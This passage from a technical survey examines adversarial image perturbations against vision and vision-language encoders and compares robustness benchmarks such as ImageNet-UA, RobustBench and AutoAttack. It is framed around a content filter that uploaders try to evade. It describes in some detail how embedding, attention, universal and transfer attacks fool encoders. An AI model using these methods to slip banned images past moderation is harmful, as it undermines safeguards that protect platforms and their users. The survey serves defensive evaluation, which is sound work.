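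Silva and colleagues also attacked the attention matrix, which the encoder computes before the embedding. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, and each layer's attention matrix holds the weight that every patch gives to every other. The attack multiplies each last-layer weight for the clean picture by the corresponding weight for the perturbed one, and searches for a perturbation that makes the sum of these products small. This shifts attention away from the patches that mattered in the clean picture, toward less relevant ones.

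Attacking attention alone was less effective than attacking the embedding in classification, with a success rate of 83.5% to 86.4%, but it did more harm in tasks that depend on the position of objects, such as captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. The captioning model BLIP-2 scored 1.29 on clean photographs by CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote. With perturbations of up to 8/255 computed on CLIP's image encoder, its score fell to 0.19 after an attack on the embedding, 0.08 after an attack on attention and 0.07 after both together. Testing only with attacks on the final embedding can therefore understate the danger to a chatbot, which uses more of the encoder's output than a classifier does.

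### One perturbation for every picture

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single faint pattern could change a small convolutional network's answer on 93.7% of images. Most later methods needed a classifier's output. As *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) points out, they don't apply directly to an encoder, which outputs only a feature vector. That paper introduced AdvEncoder, which trains a second network to generate the perturbation and works on the frequency content of images. An earlier method, pre-trained adversarial perturbations (PAP), concentrates on the encoder's early layers, which tend to change little during fine-tuning.

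Zhou and colleagues tested AdvEncoder and PAP as an attacker who does not know the task would use them. For an encoder trained on ImageNet, they computed perturbations on the small images of CIFAR-10, then used them to attack a traffic-sign classifier. They also applied 19 common corruptions to the attacked images to see whether these would remove the perturbations. Even at the highest severity, AdvEncoder succeeded more than 40% of the time, and PAP more than 55% except under Gaussian blur. Many of the corruptions also greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

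A universal perturbation usually needs a larger budget than one made for a single image. In figures Silva and colleagues collected for CLIP, three universal attacks with a budget of 12/255 prevented the model from ranking the correct caption first for 93.6% to 95.5% of images in COCO, a standard captioned dataset. Their own attack, computed separately for each image, reached 99.8% with a budget of 2/255.

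### Steering the encoder towards a chosen image

The targeted attack by Lei and colleagues falls between universal and individual perturbations. The attacker trains a generator, a network that takes a picture $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ for it. With $x' = x + G(x)$, training minimises

$$2\,\|g(x') - g(x_t)\|_2 + \|x' - x\|_2.$$

The first term pulls the embedding towards that of the target image, and the second keeps the change small. Once trained, the generator makes a new perturbation in a single pass. A skilled attacker could therefore publish it for uploaders to use, like the ready-made overlay described earlier.

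Lei and colleagues tried the attack on ten ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, each with a different method, nine without labels and one with them. They counted a success only when the victim's classifier gave the attacked picture the same class as the target image. When they trained the generator on animal photographs and attacked an animal classifier, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time on average. When they trained the generator on CIFAR-10 instead, the average fell to 60.8%, ranging from 21.2% to 98.3% depending on the encoder. Having pictures like the victim's therefore helps the attacker a good deal, and the filter's opponents have such pictures. A single shared perturbation did much worse than the generator, with average success rates of 9% to 76% on the three datasets, compared with almost 100% for the generator.

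CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder was about as vulnerable as the small encoders, with attack success rates between 67.7% and 100%. But the paper gives no numerical value for $\varepsilon$, so these rates are hard to compare with results at a stated budget. The tasks are also easy, with ten classes each.

Zini and colleagues found more mixed results for vision-language models. They attacked only the image encoders of four open models, prompted each model for a one-sentence description, and used a separate language model to judge whether two descriptions matched. With a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), untargeted attacks succeeded on 93.0% to 99.8% of images. Targeted attacks, which paired 1,000 images with random others, succeeded on 41% for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. An overly strict judge would inflate the untargeted rates and lower the targeted ones,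 but is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them.

Phi-3.5-Vision may not be highly robust to targeted attacks, although Zini and colleagues describe it that way. When they quadrupled the perturbation budget, the attack's success rate fell from 2.0% to 1.6%, even though the larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows. This suggests that the search got stuck, and a better search might well find more successful attacks.

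### Whether the perturbation survives fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning makes the victim's encoder different from the public one. To test how much this protects the victim, Lei and colleagues fully fine-tuned six of their encoders on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset, and attacked the resulting classifiers. The targeted attack's average success rate was still at least 99% for five of the six, and 84% for the sixth.

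Their explanation is that a well-trained encoder changes little during fine-tuning, because most of the learning happens in the head. That is plausible here, but the test required little change to the encoders, since STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on medical scans would probably change an encoder more, and these results don't show how much protection that would add.

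Cruder changes to the encoder don't reliably remove the weakness either. Zhou and colleagues deleted a growing share of one encoder's weights. The attacks weakened only slightly, and only once at least 60% of the weights were gone. By then, accuracy on clean images had fallen by nearly 30%.

The platform could also collect attacked pictures and train on them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* describes an early test of this idea, which added ten universal perturbations at random to half of the training images and trained the network for five more passes over the data. A new perturbation, computed for the updated network, still changed the answer on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the figure was 80.0%. Retraining on earlier perturbations therefore gave little protection against an attacker who could compute a new one. Later methods for hardening an encoder, such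 as Gen-AF and ZePAD, aim to do better.

### How closely the surrogate must resemble the victim

An attack can fail almost completely if the attacker guesses the wrong encoder. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, the combined attack by Silva and colleagues kept the correct caption from ranking first for 99.1% of pictures when they computed it on the victim's own encoder, CLIP's ViT-B/16. Perturbations computed on that encoder succeeded for 6.4% of pictures against a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, and for 2.4% against ALBEF, a different vision-language model.

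Perturbations transfer much better between similar encoders. The encoders that Lei and colleagues studied share an architecture and a training set, and differ only in training method. Perturbations computed on the SimCLR encoder succeeded on the eight others 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 56.4% for those computed on an encoder trained with SwAV, a clustering method. (The averages in the paper are higher because they include each encoder's attack on itself.) Success still varied widely by target, with the SwAV perturbations succeeding 93.3% of the time on one encoder and 3.6% on another.

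The X-Transfer attack makes up for not knowing the victim by using many surrogates. Huang and colleagues assembled pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders and looked for one universal perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, that would fool them all. Running every encoder at every step would be slow, so the program picks a quarter of the pool each time, choosing those with the highest values of

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}.$$

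Here $R_i$ is a running average of the attack's recent loss on encoder $i$, which is high when the current perturbation fails to fool that encoder. The second term is larger for encoders that the program has rarely picked, where $n_i$ is the number of times it has picked encoder $i$ and $n$ is the total number of picks so far. The program therefore trains the perturbation mostly on the encoders that are hard to fool.

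The attack succeeded more often on models outside the pool as the pool grew, and the resulting perturbation disrupted zero-shot classification, image search, captioning and question answering. Huang and colleagues found that the rule for picking encoders was not the main reason, which suggests that the number and variety of surrogates mattered more. The attack was tested on CLIP encoders and vision-language models, so we don't know whether it would also fool a DINO or MAE encoder. Even so, the results mean that switching the filter from one CLIP encoder to another is weak protection.

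### Hardened surrogates and the value of secrecy

A surrogate's training also affects how well its perturbations transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reported in December 2025 that adversarially trained models make better surrogates than ordinary ones. A month earlier, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) had found that the best surrogate depends on the victim, with attackers doing best when both models are hardened or both are ordinary. Both studies attacked complete classifiers through their labels, so they bear on encoders only indirectly. The table gives the victim's average accuracy on ImageNet images after the attack, so lower figures mean better transfer.

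| Surrogate | Victim | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 32.9% | 42.6% |
| hardened | ordinary | 26.6% | 67.6% |
| ordinary | hardened | 48.1% | 70.0% |
| hardened | hardened | 13.2% | 67.4% |

The studies agree that a hardened surrogate works better against a hardened victim. Awad and colleagues suggest a reason. They mapped the pixels that most influenced the models' answers and found that hardened models relied more on whole parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary models relied more on texture and background. If hardened models share these features, a perturbation that disrupts them in one model should disrupt them in others.

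Awad et al. and Fenaux et al. disagree sharply about ordinary victims, probably in large part because their experiments were designed differently. Awad et al. trained their hardened models against a budget of only 2/255 and then attacked with 16/255. Fenaux et al. attacked with 4/255 and took their defended models from RobustBench, the public ranking of hardened classifiers. A lightly hardened surrogate may keep many of the weaknesses of an ordinary one. One result from Fenaux et al. is consistent with this. Of the nine attacks they tested, the most effective by far against ordinary victims when the surrogate was hardened was one that first retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate, which may undo some of the hardening.

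Fenaux and colleagues then asked what an attacker gains from learning whether the victim is hardened. They treated the choice of model as a game in which the attacker and defender either choose at the same time or the attacker sees the defender's choice first. With the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet, the victim's error rate was 36.07% when the defender's choice was hidden and 36.41% when the attacker could see it. Across nine attacks and two datasets, seeing the choice made no difference in seven of the 18 cases and raised the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points in the rest.

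Hiding whether the encoder is hardened helps so little because hardening is usually the defender's best choice, so the attacker can guess it. A platform with a hardened encoder therefore loses almost no protection by saying so, as long as it doesn't reveal which encoder it uses. Hardening itself helps far more. If the defender in the VNI-FGSM example openly used an ordinary model, the error rate would be 58.16%.

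### What a popular public encoder gives away

Meta's ViT-L version of DINOv2 has about 303 million weights and outputs 1,024 numbers, so a two-class linear head adds only 2,050 weights. An attacker who downloads the encoder is missing fewer than one in 100,000 of the classifier's weights. Zhou and colleagues call this a quasi-white-box setting. When they froze the encoder and adversarially trained only the head, the PAP and AdvEncoder attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average.

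The encoder makes up a much smaller share of the weights in a vision-language model, between 1.6% and 18% in the four models that Zini and colleagues attacked. This helps the attacker, who can skip the more computationally intensive language model and compute gradients through the encoder alone. A bigger language model behind the same encoder doesn't increase the computation needed for the attack.

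A widely used encoder is more exposed to these attacks. If the platform keeps its choice of encoder secret, an attacker will try a popular one first, and can reuse a successful perturbation against every other system built on it. A less common encoder from a different family would be harder to guess, but that protection ends when someone finds out which encoder it is. When comparing candidates, the platform should therefore assume that the attacker has the encoder's weights, and should test attacks aimed directly at the embeddings as well as attacks on any finished classifier.

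## Measuring robustness across many perturbation types

Suppose the platform attacks each candidate encoder with pixel noise, warps and snow, at several budgets each. It can't directly compare the resulting accuracies across attacks. An accuracy of 30% may be excellent under Snow and poor under Elastic if Snow lowers most models' accuracy more. To rank the encoders, the platform has to choose the budgets, adjust for the strength of each attack and combine the accuracies, and each of these choices can change which encoder ranks first.

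### Correcting for the strength of an attack

The earlier ImageNet-UA paper, from 2019, measures how hard an attack is by training against it. Adversarial training accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$, is the best accuracy that a fixed architecture reaches under attack $A$ at budget $\varepsilon$ after adversarial training against $A$. A model $M$ then receives a score called unforeseen adversarial robustness (UAR), which covers six budgets:

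$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

A score of 50 means that the model's accuracies add up to half the total that networks trained against that attack achieve. On the 100-class ImageNet subset the paper uses, those reference networks are ResNet-50s, so a stronger architecture could in principle score above 100.

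The main metric, mUAR, is the mean UAR over six attacks: $\ell_1$, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. It excludes $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ because defenders usually train on those, and a model's score on the attack it was trained on can be misleading. In the paper, doubling the $\ell_\infty$ training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the network's UAR against $\ell_\infty$ from 82.6 to 89.1 but lowered its mUAR from 42.2 to 37.5.

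UAR divides one sum by another instead of averaging six ratios, which gives the strong budgets less weight. In an invented case with two budgets, the reference networks keep 80% and 10% accuracy and the model keeps 72% and 1%. Dividing the sums gives 81, while averaging the two ratios gives 50. Dividing the sums is more stable, because one tiny denominator can't change the result much, but the score barely reflects the model's failure at the stronger budget.

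### Why a single budget misleads

The same paper tested a ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 9,600, or 37.6 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The network seemed to defend well against small Elastic warps, but large ones showed that its robustness to $\ell_2$ had not carried over. Someone who tested only one small budget would have concluded that $\ell_2$ training protects against warps.

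This may be because the training already covered some of the small warps. As calculated earlier, shifting one sharp edge by a pixel produces an $\ell_2$ change of 25.9. That is within this network's training budget, but larger warps soon exceed it.

Testing several budgets doesn't help if the range is much harsher for one attack than for another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* shows this by deliberately choosing uneven ranges, which make the $\ell_1$ and elastic attacks look stronger than they do in the full results. The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA matches the attacks by difficulty instead:

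1. The lowest budget is the largest one at which an adversarially trained network still does about as well as an ordinary network does on clean images (within 3 points of 87%).
2. The highest budget is the smallest one that pushes a trained network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
3. Starting from the lowest budget, the tester keeps doubling it up to the highest and computes ATA at each step.
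4. The tester keeps the six budgets whose ATA values lie closest, taken together, to those of the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

For Gabor, the budgets range from 6.25 to 3,200, so the tester picks six out of ten. The match across attacks is only approximate, since doubling the budget may strengthen one attack much more than another. The transfer study therefore draws only conclusions that don't depend on the exact scaling, such as that one training method does better than another at every useful budget.

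### From UAR to UA2

The later version of ImageNet-UA, by Kaufmann and colleagues, drops the correction for difficulty. Its measure, unforeseen adversarial accuracy (UA2), is the mean accuracy over the eight core attacks, each at one budget $\varepsilon_A$:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

UA2 is easier to interpret and compute than mUAR. A UA2 of 20 means that the model correctly classifies 20% of attacked images, averaged over the attacks. Computing it takes eight attack runs per model, whereas mUAR takes 36. Adding an attack doesn't require training reference networks, and the score doesn't depend on their quality, whereas a poorly trained reference network inflates every model's UAR.

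One drawback is that the attacks no longer influence the ranking equally, and those under which models' accuracies differ most have the most influence. Among ten models that Kaufmann and colleagues list, accuracy ranges from 0% to 52.6% under JPEG and from 0.4% to 23.8% under Glitch. JPEG can therefore contribute up to 6.6 points to the difference in UA2 between two of these models, and Glitch up to 2.9.

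The headline score also uses only the medium budgets, so a model that fails only under stronger warps can still score well. Running the benchmark's low, medium and high levels would catch much of what a single level misses, and it takes 24 attack runs, still fewer than mUAR needs.

### Mean, lowest and union accuracy

UA2 is a mean, so it can hide a failure against one attack. The lowest accuracy over the attacks shows such a failure, but it still treats each attack separately, unlike union accuracy (the worst-case accuracy defined earlier). The table lists which of ten images, numbered 1 to 10, each of two invented encoders still classifies correctly.

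| | Noise | Warp | Snow | Mean | Lowest | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder M | 1–9 | 1–8 | 1–4 | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Encoder N | 1–6 | 5–10 | 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 60% | 60% | 10% |

Encoder M has higher mean and union accuracy, but N has higher accuracy when each encoder faces its most damaging attack. M repeatedly fails on the same difficult images, while N fails on different images under different attacks. An attacker who can try all three attacks therefore fools N on every image except image 6.

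To calculate union accuracy, a platform has to record the result for every image under every attack, because separate accuracy figures for each attack aren't enough. Published tables rarely include these per-image results.

Whether a mean is acceptable depends on what it averages over. Croce and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini's criticism of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for averaging over attacks instead of taking the worst case. Averaging makes little sense when several attacks search the same allowed set of perturbations, because an attacker would use the most effective one. An average over perturbation types is easier to defend, as discussed earlier.

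MultiRobustBench reports both a mean and a lowest score, after correcting for difficulty. For a model $h$, let $P$ be one attack type at one strength, and let $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ be the accuracy of the best model against it, which Dai and colleagues estimate by adversarial training. The two competitiveness ratios are

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

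The first measure averages the ratios, unlike UAR, so strong attacks count as much as weak ones. The second is the lowest ratio for any single attack, not a union score, so it can still make a model like encoder N look more robust than it is.

The best worst-case ratio was 3.30. A classifier that always answered "cat" would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack. Its ratio would be at least 10, so it would top the worst-case ranking.

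The benchmark's other measure, the stability constant, shows how sharply accuracy drops just beyond the attacks that the defender prepared for:

$$L_\alpha(h) = \max_{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)| \le \alpha} \frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}.$$

Here $P_1$ is an attack the defender knew, $P_2$ is a different test attack of similar difficulty, and $s$ measures an attack's difficulty, for example by its budget. If a defender trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.50, a budget of 0.51 shouldn't cause a large drop in accuracy. A low constant is useful only alongside good accuracy, since a classifier that always predicts the same class has a constant of zero.

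### Attack success rate

Robust accuracy combines two kinds of error, because a model can get an image wrong before the attack or because of it. Attack success rate covers only the second kind. If the images that the model first got wrong stay wrong under attack, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank models differently. In Kaufmann and colleagues' results, an ordinary Swin-base transformer has 85.3% accuracy on clean images and 16.2% under Glitch, while a ResNet-50 hardened against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations has 54.5% and 14.4%. The transformer has the higher robust accuracy, but the attack succeeds on about 81% of the images the transformer classified correctly when clean, compared with 74% for the ResNet-50.

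Robust accuracy is more relevant for the content filter, since a misclassified banned picture gets through whether or not the attack caused the mistake. Attack success rate better measures how much error the attack adds. However, it can make a weak classifier look more robust than it is, because the classifier may be right only on easy images that are also hard to attack.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, avoid part of this problem by attacking only images that every model in a comparison classifies correctly, so all the models start from 100% accuracy on the same images. This left between 513 and 686 of their 1,000 test images in each of four comparisons. However, the weakest model determines which images remain, and the filter removes most of the difficult ones.

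### Weak attacks and AutoAttack

All these measures depend on the attack's search, since a badly tuned attack makes a model look safer than it is. AutoAttack, the standard test for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations, reduces this risk by running four attacks whose settings nobody has to tune:

- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size and the usual cross-entropy loss.
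- APGD-DLR uses the same search but a different loss, based on the correct class's lead over its rivals. Multiplying all the model's scores by a constant doesn't change this loss, so an overconfident model can't weaken the attack merely by having very large scores.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer to a chosen class.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack, which uses the model's outputs but no gradients.

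Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, so the final figure is a union accuracy over four search methods within one perturbation type.

The documentation for RobustBench, the public ranking by Croce and colleagues, includes a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary PGD attack left a hardened network with 58% accuracy. APGD-CE reduced this to 54%, and APGD-DLR then fooled the network on one more image, lowering accuracy to 52%. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the choice of attack alone can lower a score by several points.

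AutoAttack needs a classifier's scores, so testing an encoder with it requires adding a classification head. It is also slow. Wang and colleagues report that testing one large model on 1,000 images took about 5.4 hours on one H100 GPU.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Some defences make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A larger change may still fool the system.

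RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence for this reason: those with zero gradients, those that make random choices while classifying, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each image. Attackers can get around the first by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient, and around the second by averaging the gradient over many random runs. But these methods need adjusting to each defence, so Croce and colleagues would rather leave such defences out than overstate their robustness.

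If a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box one, the white-box evaluation may be overestimating robustness, since access to the model should make an attack stronger. One defence on CIFAR-10 had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and Square Attack, its black-box component, accounted for more than ten points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack brings accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient-based attacks.

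The 30 restarts are a simple example of an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed for the specific defence being tested. Researchers who try to design such attacks against their own defences often fail to find the weakness. Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others that broke several defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks. If the content filter compresses every upload before encoding it, for example, an attack that ignores the compression may fail for that reason alone. The attacker can include an approximation of the compression in the search, much as the JPEG attack in ImageNet-UA does.

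### Test attacks that shape the choice of model

A score against unforeseen attacks is meaningless if the defender has already used those attacks. ImageNet-UA forbids training on its core attacks, but Dai and colleagues use a stricter criterion, defining the defender's "knowledge set" as the attacks that inform the choice of model.

By that definition, a platform that picks the encoder with the highest UA2 can no longer use the eight core attacks as a fresh test. The winner's score is likely to overestimate its accuracy against new attacks somewhat, because luck on those eight helped it win. The platform could instead compare candidates on ImageNet-UA's eleven spare attacks and keep the core eight for a final check, provided the encoders' developers hadn't tuned on the core eight either.

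The same problem can arise for a whole field. If everyone develops defences against AutoAttack, some of those defences will work only against AutoAttack. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from other attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

### What RobustBench covers

As of May 2026, RobustBench ranks models by robustness to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, $\ell_2$ perturbations and common corruptions. The CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$, and the ImageNet budget for $\ell_\infty$ is 4/255. A 2022 extension added twelve corruptions that use the geometry of the scene, such as fog that thickens with distance. In 2021, Croce and colleagues named patches, several pixel budgets at once and optimised corruptions as possible additions, but the project's current description includes none of them.

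The top model in the CIFAR-10 table for $\ell_\infty$ has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, while an ordinary network has 94.78% and 0%. The table's newest entries date from 2024. These figures are probably among the most reliable in the field, but each applies to one perturbation type and one budget.

The project's own documentation shows that a ranking on one type of perturbation may be a poor guide to performance under other changes. On 1,000 images with severe artificial fog, the ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks hardened against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Hardened networks do better on average across the full set of corruptions, so fog is an unfavourable case for them, but a platform that looked only at the $\ell_\infty$ column would miss this weakness.

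### Ranking models by their gradients, without an attack

Wang and colleagues propose to judge robustness without choosing an attack at all. They start from an observation about hardened models, whose gradients tend to follow the visible structure of a picture, while those of fragile models look more like scattered noise. Their method, structural gradient alignment (SGA), turns this into a score:

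1. Take a few unlabelled public images, such as ten portraits, and treat the model's own answer to each as the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, as PGD does at each step.
3. Keep the signs of the gradient, usually after dropping the smallest values, and turn them into a greyscale map.
4. Find the strongest edges in this map and in the original image, which gives two black-and-white outlines, $B^g$ and $B^x$.
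5. Measure how well the outlines match, for example by their overlap $2|B^g \cap B^x| / (|B^g| + |B^x|)$, and average over the images.

Wang and colleagues tested SGA on 38 systems in four groups, including classifiers, CLIP-type models and vision-language models. They counted how often SGA put two models from the same group in the same order as PGD or AutoAttack. With ten public images and no knowledge of the true ranking, it agreed with PGD on 83.7% of pairs on average, compared with 74.3% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing. It ranked 14 classifiers in about 18 seconds. Scrambling the positions of the gradient values lowered agreement to 62.1%, which suggests that much of the signal comes from their spatial pattern.

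Agreement varied widely between groups, which the average does not show. It was about 96% for classifiers under $\ell_2$ attacks, but that group was easy to rank because twelve of its thirteen networks are ResNets that one team hardened with four different budgets, and their order under attack follows the training budget exactly. Agreement was 77% to 80% for the CLIP-type models and 70% to 76% for the vision-language models, which are closer to what the platform would use.

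SGA also has 4,608 possible settings. When Wang and colleagues used the true ranking to choose the setting, agreement rose to 97.8%, which they take as a sign of how well the method could work. This is weak evidence, because five vision-language models can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a few of the settings may match the true ranking by chance.

The larger difficulty for an unknown threat is that Wang and colleagues test SGA only by its agreement with $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They reasonably argue that nobody can foresee every future attack, but they don't check whether SGA predicts accuracy under warps, snow or patches. If SGA merely reproduces the $\ell_\infty$ ranking, it also misses whatever that ranking misses. And all the vision networks they tested were adversarially trained, except for one ordinary ResNet-50 and the original CLIP encoder, so the results are almost no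 help in choosing among ordinary encoders.

TeCoA, a hardened CLIP model, ranks first of seven under PGD but usually fifth under SGA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods may capture different properties. SGA's ranking of this model could also be wrong, and testing the model with other types of attack would help to show which explanation is right.

SGA looks useful for its proposed role of sorting a large number of hardened models before slower tests. It can't replace those tests, because a model with a good alignment score may still let through a picture that an attack could find. A developer who knew about the score could also train a model's gradients to score well, and nobody has yet shown that this would make the model harder to fool with a warp.

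## How standard pretrained encoders rank under different perturbations

Most downloadable encoders have had no adversarial training. A white-box $\ell_\infty$ attack at the usual budget reduces nearly all of these standard encoders to zero accuracy, so it can't be used to rank them. They differ widely under warps, masks, colour shifts and corruptions, but their ranking depends on the perturbation, what the attacker knows and the task.

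### Results on ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann and colleagues ran their eight core attacks on both standard and hardened models. The table gives accuracy in percent at the medium budgets. The first four models are standard, and the last two were adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255. B and L stand for "base" and "large". ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image.

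| Attack | DINOv2 ViT-L | ConvNeXt-V2-L | Swin-B | ResNet-50 | ViT-B, hardened | ConvNeXt-B, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 86.1 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 15.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| JPEG | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 39.1 | 31.4 | 4.4 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 34.4 | 24.6 | 6.3 | 47.2 | 47.9 |
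| Glitch | 17.7 | 21.4 | 16.2 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 16.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 15.5 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 30.2 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 23.1 | 32.0 | 0.9 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| UA2 (mean from JPEG to Gabor) | 27.7 | 19.2 | 15.2 | 1.6 | 25.8 | 22.3 |

ConvNeXt-V2-L scores 11 points higher than ResNet-50 on clean accuracy and almost 18 points higher on UA2. It was not designed for robustness, so some resistance to the UA2 attacks seems to have come with general progress in computer vision. But both networks score zero against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

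ConvNeXt-V2-L scores 4 to 13 points higher than the hardened ViT-B under five of the eight attacks (Elastic, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel and Gabor). But it scores 13 points lower on Wood, 23 lower on Snow and 53 lower on JPEG, and its UA2 is 6.6 points lower. The JPEG attack allows almost as much fine control as changing the pixels directly, which may be why the standard models that score zero under $\ell_\infty$ also score zero under JPEG.

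The two networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. But it does show that the mean is a poor guide to how a network handles particular perturbations. If uploaders only bent pictures or covered them with coloured shapes, the content filter would do better with the standard network, even though the adversarially trained one has the higher mean score.

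### DINOv2's doubtful lead

DINOv2 has the highest UA2 in the table, and its 15.3% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack would be remarkable for a model without adversarial training. The paper gives two figures for that attack, 15.3% in its main results and 27.7% in a shorter table. The 27.7% is probably a copying error, because it matches DINOv2's UA2 in the main results, and a separate test in the appendix also gives 15.3%.

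DINOv2's accuracy falls below even the lower figure under a stronger attack. Kaufmann and colleagues attacked it again with APGD-CE, the first component of AutoAttack, and then with a targeted version that tries to make the model predict particular wrong classes. They ran the same attacks on a ResNet-50 hardened at 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Budget | DINOv2, PGD | DINOv2, APGD-CE | DINOv2, both APGD attacks | Hardened ResNet-50, PGD | Hardened ResNet-50, both APGD attacks |
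|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 43.6 |
| 4/255 | 15.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 33.8 |
| 8/255 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 18.4 |

In the PGD column, quadrupling the budget lowers DINOv2's accuracy by only 2.3 points, compared with 22.9 for the hardened network. Such a small drop suggests that PGD is failing to find perturbations that would fool DINOv2. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this error reversed the ranking. At 8/255, DINOv2 had 37.7% accuracy under PGD and the hardened ResNet-50 had 15.7%, but under the stronger attacks they had 0.0% and 13.6%.

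This also casts doubt on DINOv2's UA2, because all eight core attacks search with ordinary PGD. Its two lowest scores, 14.2% under Snow and 14.3% under JPEG, are very close to the 14.4% that survives PGD at 8/255. PGD may be getting stuck on about one image in seven. If those images survived all eight attacks for that reason alone, DINOv2's real UA2 would be about 13.5, below both ConvNeXt-V2-L and Swin-B. This guess is pessimistic, because some of those images would probably survive a mild warp anyway. But DINOv2's first place remains uncertain until someone repeats the eight attacks with a stronger search.

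### What raises a standard model's UA2

ConvNeXt has two versions that can be compared at the same model size. The second adds self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer. At about 28 million weights, UA2 rises from 5.1 in the first version to 9.8 in the second. It rises from 9.7 to 14.9 at 89 million weights and from 10.6 to 19.1 at 198 million. Clean accuracy improves by only 0.9 to 1.5 points, which greatly understates the gain in robustness. Because the second version introduced both changes together, this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

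Larger networks also did better, up to a point. UA2 almost doubled from the smallest to the largest of these second-version networks, but the even larger "huge" version scores 17.7 in the main table (the text gives 19.1). Training the 198-million-weight network on a larger labelled collection, ImageNet-22K, as well as ImageNet-1K raised its clean accuracy from 85.8% to 87.3% but its UA2 only from 19.1 to 19.2.

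Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, had mixed effects on ResNet-50. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised UA2 from 1.6 to 6.1. DeepAugment raised it only to 3.0 but helped much more against common corruptions. It reduced mean corruption error (mCE), the usual measure for these, from 76.7 to 61.1, the best (lowest) of six ResNet-50s that Kaufmann and colleagues compared. The two with the worst mCE, 85.1 and 89.0, were adversarially trained and had the highest UA2 scores, 10.0 and 13.9. Choosing among these six by mCE would therefore rule out the two that best resist optimised attacks.

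### Thirty-six models under changes fixed in advance

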